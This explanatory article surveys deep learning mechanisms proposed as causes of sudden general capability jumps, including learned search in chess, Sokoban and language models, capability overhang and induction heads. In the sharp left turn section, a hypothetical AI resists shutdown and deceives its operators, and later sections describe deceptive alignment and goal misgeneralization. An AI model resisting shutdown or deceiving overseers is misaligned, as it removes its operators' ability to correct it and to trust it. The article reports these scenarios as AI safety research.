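# Deep learning mechanisms that could produce sudden jumps in general capability

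## What a sudden jump in general capability would be, and how the question arose in 2022

A general capability jump is a large gain in an AI system's ability across many kinds of task over a short stretch of training, scaling or use. Some AI safety researchers fear such a jump because the alignment methods that made the weaker system do what its developers intended could fail on the stronger one, with little time for anyone to notice. Researchers have proposed several deep learning mechanisms that might cause a jump: search procedures that form inside a network, learning from examples in a prompt, a late switch from memorizing to generalizing, abilities that appear only in larger models, and reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning.

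### How a network learns, and what it ends up aiming at

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes training as repeated correction, in which the network processes an example and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the output when it is wrong. Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In post-training, they refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the finished model.

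Pretraining loss is the score that the first stage of training is designed to lower. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. The loss at a single position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 1 in 100.

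This average falls in a very regular way as developers add parameters (weights), data or computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the formula as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α). Here C is the amount of the resource, L∞ is the floor that loss approaches as C grows, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss above that floor shrinks. The exponent is often small. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. The same work cautions that the formula is an empirical fit to a particular regime and that its slope can differ in another.

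Researchers still debate why the curve should be so smooth. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trace it to the text. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, and a small dataset contains too much sampling noise for a model to pick up a weak correlation. More data therefore lets the model use context from further back, and each distance has its own data threshold. If correlations fade with distance n as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given context reaching back n tokens, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ), then the loss above the floor should fall with the number of training tokens P as P^(−γ/(2β)). This prediction matched the curves of small models they trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) describes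 a rival explanation, in which the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, produces a power law even when the data contain none.

Loss is an average over tokens, so the loss curve can be smooth even if many of the model's abilities change abruptly. If a model suddenly acquires an ability that matters for one token in ten thousand, and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0005.

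Loss and reward also differ from what a trained system aims at. They belong to the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes, while the learned objective is what the trained system's behavior aims at. Training changes the weights only through outputs on training examples, so it cannot distinguish two aims that produce the same outputs there. Suppose human raters reward a model for correct answers and can check every question in the training set. A model that aims to be right and a model that aims to convince the raters will earn the same reward, but their answers will differ on questions the raters cannot check.

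Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used evolution to argue that the two objectives diverge in practice. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of dangers published in June 2022, compares natural selection to the training process. Natural selection optimized human ancestors only for reproductive fitness, but it produced people who pursue food, sex and much else, and who use contraception.

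### Sudden over what?

A change can be sudden over training steps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes beneath smooth loss curves. They split the loss by individual example and by direction of movement in the space of weights, then grouped the examples whose loss dropped at the same time. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, many S-shaped drops at different times had added up to a smooth curve. The curves for individual examples separated the digit positions, but only the further split by direction also recovered the skill of carrying a digit.

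A jump can also be sudden over model scale. Researchers train models of different sizes, compare them at the end of training, and find that the small ones fail at a task while the larger ones succeed, with little intermediate performance. No single network goes through this change, so a developer sees it as an unexpected difference between one training run and the next.

A jump across model sizes and a jump during training can have a common cause, as Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a public family of small language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. They searched the copies saved during training to find when each model could first continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right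 answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied randomly between runs. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never learned it. An ability that seems to appear with scale when finished models are compared can therefore come from a jump during training that the small models had not reached when training stopped. The tasks were narrow, though, and each required predicting only one token.

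A third possibility is that capability jumps during use, when the weights stay fixed but the prompt or the model's surroundings change. The model might be given a worked example, a store of notes, a tool, or room to write out intermediate steps. It can then go from failing to succeeding within a single conversation. The change would not appear in a plot of training loss, and a test before release would catch it only if the testers happened to try the right input.

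Comparing released products also causes confusion, because a smooth trend looks like a jump when the releases are far apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and both gains fit the long-run trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks. At that rate, a 25-fold gain takes about 32 months, close to the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

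Yet GPT-5's release disappointed many people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes this to more frequent releases, which had already shown users most of the improvement gradually. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after GPT-4 lost the lead on Epoch's capabilities index in February 2024, the median time a model stayed on top was about seven weeks. Growth that doubles every seven months advances by about 17% in seven weeks. The same growth can therefore look like a 25-fold leap to someone who compares only the endpoints and like a series of modest steps to someone who follows each release. Deciding which description is right requires data on the models in between.

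### The sharp left turn

The worry about jumps took its best-known form in June 2022, when Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, published the essay *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares expected that at some point a team would build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most impressive feats. He predicted that, at the same time, the system's alignment would prove shallow and fail to generalize. Soares called this a "sharp left turn". The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry similarly defines it as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains as it trains, but the alignment properties that held at earlier stages do not.

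Soares illustrates the idea with a fictional company, OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in many games and simulations. They teach the systems to follow objectives stated in English, to let designated characters remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. This works, so the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system's general capability suddenly jumps. Its trained habit of not dismissing bad possibilities as unlikely generalizes well because it helps with any task. But its trained acceptance of shutdown breaks down, and it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators where that is useful. Soares adds that this does not require an AI to rewrite itself into ever smarter versions, since humans outstripped chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

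Yudkowsky had already made the central claim in his list, which MIRI published: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He also predicted there that a fast gain in capabilities would break many alignment-relevant assumptions at once. Critics have since argued nearly the reverse, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes surveys the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025).

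As Soares stated it, the hypothesis runs several predictions together. Later in 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, all at the AI company DeepMind, took it apart:

- **Claim 1:** capabilities generalize far, so that the system performs well in many new domains with no training specific to them.
- **Claim 1a:** they generalize in all those domains at the same time.
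- **Claim 1b:** they do so in a discrete transition, rather than continuously.
- **Claim 2:** alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition.
- **Claim 3:** humans cannot step in, because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the problem fast enough.

Krakovna and colleagues marked claims 1a and 1b as optional. These claims make the scenario more dangerous, but a version of it remains possible without them. Capabilities could spread over two years, one domain after another, and alignment could still fail to spread with them. Evidence that progress is gradual counts against claim 1b but has little effect on claim 2. It also weakens claim 3, because gradual progress would give people more time.

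The mechanisms they proposed for claim 1 all move useful thinking out of the training process and into the running system, much as human culture accumulates knowledge faster than genes do. A network might come to search through options internally, or to reason about how to think better. It might write notes to itself and learn from them faster than training could teach it. Training might find one general procedure for learning new tasks, which would replace a collection of tricks for particular domains. Or the system might gain a longer chain of thought because someone gives it a memory, its past outputs end up in its inputs, or a prompt triggers a more effective way of reasoning step by step. They left mechanisms for claim 2 to later work, so the hypothesis began with much less detail about objectives than about skills.

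### Capability overhang

The four researchers relied on capability overhang to explain the discrete transition in claim 1b. A capability overhang exists when a system has skills it cannot use well until it gains one missing skill or input. The missing piece might be situational awareness, meaning the system's knowledge of what it is and how its training and deployment work. It might also be a prompt that brings out abilities already in the weights, or a better way of learning from low-quality data.

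Suppose a task needs four skills, the system must get all four right, and their failures are independent. If three of the skills work 90% of the time and the fourth works 5% of the time, the system succeeds about 4% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). Making the three good skills perfect would raise that only to 5%, while raising the weak one to 90% would raise it to about 66%. If the weak skill is something general, such as keeping track of a long plan, improving it produces the same gain in every domain that needs it and where the system's other skills are already good enough.

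The product has a less obvious property, which appears when the fourth skill improves little by little:

| Reliability of the fourth skill | Success if the other three stay at 0.9 | Success if all four are equally reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 66% |

When the other three skills are already in place, success rises linearly with the missing one. An overhang makes a gain broad and large, but only as sudden as the arrival of the missing skill. The curve bends sharply upward when all the skills improve together, which involves no overhang.

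Experiments support parts of this picture. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues trained small image generators on circles and triangles of varying color and size, leaving out some combinations. The models suddenly became able to draw the missing combinations after making progress on shape, color and size separately. Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, because the researchers defined accuracy as the product of three probabilities, one for each property. They also caution against applying the result directly to large models.

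The Pythia experiments come closer to showing an overhang in a language model. An attention pattern is the set of earlier tokens from which one component of the network, an attention head, draws information. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a copy of the model that had just acquired an ability and imposed them on the copy saved before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did, so it already had much of what the task required but lacked the right attention patterns. The gain was narrow because the patterns were for that one task.

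The arithmetic's weak point is its assumption that skills combine freely. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this on skills, such as shifting a string of digits to the left or swapping neighboring digits, that were trained separately and attached to a fixed language model. Two skills that each work 90% of the time should succeed together about 81% of the time. When a model had to apply both in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it applied one skill, wrote down the result and applied the other in a second call, accuracy was 88.2% to 100%.

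Both numbers are relevant to overhang. A newly added skill may contribute far less than the product predicts, because the model has never used it with the others. The digit skills did combine well with operations they had been paired with in training, which suggests that skills learned in the same training run combine better. The gain from the second call drew on an existing overhang, since the weights already held both skills and the model lacked only an extra pass with the intermediate result written out.

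### What to ask of each mechanism

How far any of the proposed mechanisms supports the fear of a jump depends on three things. The first is whether the change is abrupt, and whether it is abrupt over training steps, model scale or the inputs the model receives in use. The second is whether the change is broad or improves only one narrow skill. The third is how it affects the learned objective.

At least three things could happen to a system's objective after a jump in capability. For example, a system that learned to fix software bugs might now also analyze medical trials. Its objective may carry over as intended, so that it tries to give doctors a true answer just as it tried to give programmers working code. The objective may instead carry over and misfire. If the system had learned to make the tests pass, which in its training nearly always meant fixing the bug, it may now look for whichever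 analysis gets past the reviewers. Or the objective may change, because further training reshapes it or because a more capable system reasons its way to different aims.

The sharp left turn essay describes both kinds of failure. Its evolutionary analogy describes a misfire, since people kept their ancestors' appetites but satisfied them in ways that no longer served reproduction. The OpenMind story describes a change, in which a system that used to accept shutdown begins to resist it. Testers could in principle detect a misfire before any jump by finding situations in which the intended and learned aims call for different actions, but if the objective changes during the jump, there is nothing for them to find beforehand.

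## Learned search: from the 2019 proposal to networks that plan

One mechanism the DeepMind researchers listed for a jump was a network that comes to search through options internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had worked out that idea three years earlier in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights. If training produces a network that also searches, there are two optimizers, and their objectives can differ. Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimization ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta").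 The network's objective is learned in training, and no programmer writes it down.

### Why training might favor search

Training can give a network rules tuned in advance, or a search procedure that works out what to do in each situation. A rule has to work in every situation it covers, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but chess and Go have a vast number of possible positions, and the best programs for them in 2019 relied on hand-written search code.

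Hubinger and colleagues express the trade-off in a toy model. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. If the network does x bits of search whenever it runs, and training must spend f(x) bits to build a searcher that good, then each situation receives

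(P − f(x))/N + x

The tuning has to be divided among N situations, but the whole search is available in each of them. If f rises ever more steeply, the best x is the point at which one more bit of search would cost N more bits to build. More diverse environments therefore favor more search. Invented numbers show how strongly, with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x²:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits per situation with rules only | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with that search |
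|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 (all the budget allows) | 100 |

There is no jump here because the best amount of search grows smoothly with N until the budget runs out. A jump becomes possible once we add reachability, a consideration from another part of the paper. Training improves a network by small steps, and a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before any of it helps. Suppose the first bit of search requires a fixed extra 2,500 bits of the budget. Search now improves performance only when N exceeds 100, and at that point the best x jumps from 0 to 50. Average performance on the training situations does not jump, since both solutions provide 100 bits at N = 100. In a new situation, for which training has tuned nothing, the network with rules has 0 bits and the network with search has 50. A switch from rules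 to search could therefore barely change the training loss and still produce a large gain on unfamiliar tasks.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple solutions could favor learned search. A list of turns through one long maze takes more space to write down than a general maze-solving procedure, so if training favors compact solutions, it might find the general procedure even when it uses only one maze. They also identify pressures against search. Developers in 2019 used far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favors rules worked out in advance, as does a limit on running time. Memory for intermediate results, however, makes search easier.

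### What a general search would need

Search means generating options, predicting what each would lead to, evaluating the outcomes and choosing an option. A chess program, for example, lists the legal moves, uses the rules to work out the positions they lead to, estimates the chance of winning from those positions, and plays the move with the best estimate.

Only the method of choosing among options carries over to other domains without further learning. To help with a software bug, the network would also need candidate repairs, a model of what each repair does to the program, and a way to score the result. A learned search would therefore give a broad gain only to a network that already knew a lot about many domains, in which case search would be the missing skill in a capability overhang. Errors in that knowledge would also carry into the search. Independent errors compound across steps,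 as they do across combined skills, so a ten-step plan is correct 35% of the time at 90% accuracy per step and 90% of the time at 99%.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with hand-written search code. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without this code. The network takes in one position and assigns a probability to every legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its developers trained it on the results of an explicit search run with an earlier model, so look-ahead would help it score well, though its design did not require it to look ahead.

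The researchers picked 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. Every solution was at least three moves long, counting each side's turn as one move. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that the right move was different. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activations for a single square with those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. If the network's answer changed, the original activations for that square carried information it needed.

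The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the destination square of the *third*. Patching the activations at that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered them by an average of only 0.55. One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the third move's destination from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

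A search compares alternative lines of play rather than following only one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for this with 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network compares the two. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. Much of this machinery responds to particular patterns, such as an opponent's capture on the square just moved to, and some of it is specific to checkmates. Cruz leaves open whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

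A network can also find the correct move internally and still output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela ranked highest after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was something else. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the late layers favored safe moves, and 87.3% of the solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations against one of these safety preferences, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training objective does not explain the failures, because Leela's explicit search, run on the same positions, gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. This is a small capability overhang, and releasing it had a modest effect on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the same intervention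 raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

### A Sokoban network that backtracks

A network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban provides more complete evidence of search. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the internal workings of a recurrent network, which repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers. The network had learned to play through two billion steps of reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game.

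The network stores its plan in grids of numbers laid over the board, with one set for each direction. A high number in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right. The researchers erased what 59 of these grids had stored from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 grids that did not hold plans lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 plan grids picked at random lowered it by 41.3%.

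The weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from each box and backward from each target, until the two ends meet. Where a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value on that square. This value spreads back along the path and weakens it, and a different path can then grow from an earlier junction. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

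To test whether the negative numbers cause the backtracking, Taufeeque and colleagues made them positive near the wall at the end of a blind alley. The network stopped backtracking, and its plan went straight through the wall. The researchers repeated the intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had faded next to a negative square. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the grids for distant moves and 48.9% in the grids for imminent moves, where negative values also have other uses.

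All the parts of a search are recognizable here. The options are partial paths, the weights that extend them encode where a push moves a box, and the strength of activation acts as an evaluation that determines which path the network chooses. The researchers found similar structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

### Planned rhymes and silent deliberation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, although it produces one token at a time and could improvise until it needs the rhyme. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of activity that stand for those words) were active at the line break, before the second line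 began. When the researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", taken from another poem, the probability of the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes that a plan must influence the target word and all the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied a similar standard to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, a model had to continue a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" rather than "a", it had to represent the word "accountant" in advance. The two smallest models always chose "a", accuracy rose with size across the middle two, and the largest got more than 80% of the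 "an" cases right. When the features for the planned noun were suppressed, models that had answered correctly failed on those cases. On couplets, the larger models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it.

Later studies disagree about how common rhyme planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three model families, but only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 relied on that information. The other models referred back to the original rhyme word as they wrote. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that small open models choose a rhyme only when they write it. In tests across 8,640 lines, no intervention at the line break redirected them. The last two studies show that being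 able to read a future word from a network's activations is weak evidence of a plan, because the network may never use that information. They don't rule out planning in larger models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the models in the last study.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model built to reason without writing out its steps. It can pass its internal state through the same four layers any number of times before it answers. Because its developers varied the number of passes in training, the state after each pass can be turned into an answer. Cui and Ye did this for 30 passes on 260 four-choice questions, presenting each question with its choices in 25 different orders. The model typically spread probability over the options at first and then concentrated it on one. In 32% of cases, it settled on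 an answer for at least three passes and later switched to another. Of the answers it abandoned, 72% were the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. It explored for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

Cases with a switch had 34% higher accuracy than cases without one. The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of switches, so if the 34% is a relative gain, accuracy without a switch was about 39%. The comparison does not show that switching caused the difference, because the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the effect of backtracking in Sokoban by preventing it, but nobody did the same with switching here. The case for calling this a search is also weaker, because the question supplies the options and the experiment does not show that the model predicts consequences.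 A system that gathered evidence slowly, starting with superficial associations, would also change its answer partway through.

### Where transformers fail to learn search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) tested whether small transformers can learn to search from unlimited, well-chosen examples, as they should if search is easy to learn. Each problem gives the model a network of points joined by one-way links, with a start and a goal, and the model must output the next point on a path between them. The difficulty depends on the look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the model must explore to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

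How well the models searched depended on the graphs they were trained on. Graphs generated at random rarely need much look-ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly when a problem needed as few as five steps. A model trained on graphs with evenly spread look-aheads, built so that shortcuts would fail, was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 points. It had learned to search efficiently by storing, for each point, the set of points reachable from there. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double from one layer to the next. However, a model trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

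As the graphs grew, the chance that a training run succeeded shrank toward zero. Adding parameters did not help. Letting the models write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but it did not help with larger graphs either. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce robust search.

A year later, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave a partial answer in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, which studies the related problem of whether any path joins two points. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this problem when no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart (9 steps for two layers, 27 for three). Training graphs within that limit push the model toward an exact method, while graphs beyond it push the model toward a crude rule based on how many links each point has. Standard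 transformers also learned the exact method when the researchers kept the training graphs within the limit.

So some failures come from examples that are too hard for the network, and better data can fix them. That may not explain the earlier result, because the networks that failed on larger graphs had eight layers, which in theory is enough for graphs of a few dozen points. The shape of the graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalization on sets of disconnected chains. All of these models were tiny compared with commercial systems and had to learn search from scratch. Reinforcement learning can give larger models another way to search, by training them to backtrack in their written reasoning.

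### How far the searches reach, and how suddenly they arrive

None of these studies transferred a learned search from one kind of task to another. The Sokoban network trained on 10 × 10 boards, and it could solve one winding level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30, because the plan faded as it grew longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved the level at 40 × 40. This extended the search, but only within the same game. Saparov and colleagues turned their graphs into logic puzzles written in English and saw much the same learning behavior, but they trained new models from scratch on the puzzles. The latent reasoning model showed one pattern across factual recall, logic and arithmetic. It is the broadest of these cases but has the least evidence of an actual search. According to the 2019 argument, diverse training should produce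 broad search. The clearest examples of learned search come from training on a single game, so they provide little evidence for or against that prediction.

The evidence that learned search arrives suddenly is thin. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the connections through which competing Sokoban paths suppress each other. They scored these connections from −1 to +1, where +1 means that each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others. The score rose from −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million training steps, within the first 1% of training. This exaggerates how abrupt the change was, because the score is exactly −1 or +1 whenever a direction's connections to itself and to the others have opposite signs, however weak they are. The connections were close to zero before the switch and kept strengthening long after it. The measurement also covers only one component of the search and does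 not show that the solve rate jumped.

In the graph experiments, larger models reached a halfway solution sooner, but the further training they needed to reach a full solution followed no pattern with size. That resembles the randomly timed jumps in the Pythia models. Performance on the "a" or "an" test rose smoothly with model size through the middle sizes. Ma and Rui's Gemma-3-27B differs from the smaller models in its family, but a single model cannot show whether the change between sizes was abrupt. The chess and rhyme studies examined fully trained networks, so they don't show when planning developed.

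### Built-in and swappable targets

A search's goal can come from the network's weights or from its input. Leela's goal is in its weights, because training shaped the network to win at chess and no input tells it to aim for a draw. The graph models read their goal from the problem, so changing one token gives the same search a different goal. The "green" experiment showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned word can also be swapped. The Sokoban network's goal comes from both sources, since the network reads the positions of the targets from the board but its weights determine that boxes should go there.

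A search with a built-in target keeps that target in a new domain. The target may not apply there, as Leela's evaluation doesn't apply outside chess, and then the search is useless. Or the target may be something that merely correlated with success in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some other red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to the red objects. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

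If its target can be swapped, the search can spread to new domains without bringing any particular aim along. When the target comes from a correctly understood user instruction, better search makes the system better at what the user asked for. But the system would pursue a target just as skillfully if it came from a misread instruction, text planted by an attacker, or a preference learned elsewhere in the network. Checking only the search would not reveal the problem, because the fault is in whatever supplies the target.

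A general capability jump through search would almost certainly require swappable targets, since fixing a bug and planning an experiment call for different ones. That weakens the simplest version of the fear, that one fixed, faulty goal would spread everywhere along with the skill. The fear remains, though, because a system could also have a fixed objective that chooses the temporary targets, much as a person who wants money takes on whatever tasks an employer sets. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a network pursues the training objective only as a means to a different objective of its own. Its search would accept new targets in every test, while the objective that selects them stayed the same.

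Giving a search the right target also does not fully determine what it will do. In Sokoban the player loses 0.1 points per step, so the training objective favors short routes, but the network's evaluation does not record length. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a steady rate and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues separated length from connection time by starting the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. The network took the longer one. In Leela, a bias toward safe moves likewise overrode solutions that the look-ahead had already found. If a search like these were transferred to a new domain, such biases could persist even after someone had replaced the target.

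## In-context learning: new tasks without new weights, since 2020

A prompt can specify the task a language model should perform. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 only to predict the next token, then gave it tasks as text, using an instruction, some worked examples (typically 10 to 100) or both. They kept the model's weights the same for every task and called this in-context learning.

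Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a pretrained model to each new task by training it further on thousands of labeled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words, add three-digit numbers and use an invented word after seeing one definition, all with the same weights. Learning from the prompt gave access to many tasks at once, and any later improvement in how a model uses its prompt could raise performance on every task that a prompt can describe.

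Brown and colleagues compared eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that in-context learning improved fairly smoothly with model size on most tasks, rather than appearing abruptly. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, performance rose faster when the prompt contained examples than when it contained only an instruction. Still, the examples often added little. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. It still struggled with some tests, such as judging whether one statement follows from another.

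Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or merely recognizes one it met in training. If it only recognizes tasks, a good prompt releases a capability overhang, meaning abilities the model already had, and the gains are limited to tasks covered by the training data, whereas a model that learns from the prompt could pick up tasks that nobody trained it on. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) draws the same distinction and observes that theoretical studies had tested novelty mainly within the narrow type of task each one used.

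### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a model has read "blue cup red hat blue" and must predict the next word. The first head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each word into the position after it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | blue | cup | red | hat | blue |
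| Label added by the first head | none | after "blue" | after "cup" | after "red" | after "hat" |

When the current word is "blue", the second head, called the induction head, looks for an earlier position labeled "after blue", finds "cup" there, and raises the probability that "cup" comes next. Once the model has written "cup", the same procedure makes "red" more likely. It works for any words, even in random sequences that never occurred in training. A looser version, which matches similar words as well as identical ones, could complete less literal patterns.

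Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models covers perhaps 1–2% of training.

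Most abrupt changes don't show up in the average loss, but this one left a bump in the loss curve. It also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. An attention head finds tokens by comparing what it is looking for with a "key" that describes each token. An induction head needs a key that describes the *previous* token, and normally an earlier layer has to supply that information. The researchers let each head blend the two keys:

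new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets the proportion s, which lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models, which normally never form induction heads, now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the researchers removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models they had only correlational evidence, in some cases from just 15 saved copies per training run. They noted that the models might have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would have enabled induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

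### From copying to carrying out tasks

Making better use of a long text is different from learning a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) separated the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by comparing induction heads with "function vector" heads. Function vector heads output a compact representation of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this representation to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

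The two kinds of head overlap a little, so the researchers disabled the strongest of one kind while sparing the strongest of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads reduced it a lot, and the gap widened with model size. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads usually mattered more. The sudden window therefore shows when models start copying, but not when they develop the broader ability that made GPT-3 useful.

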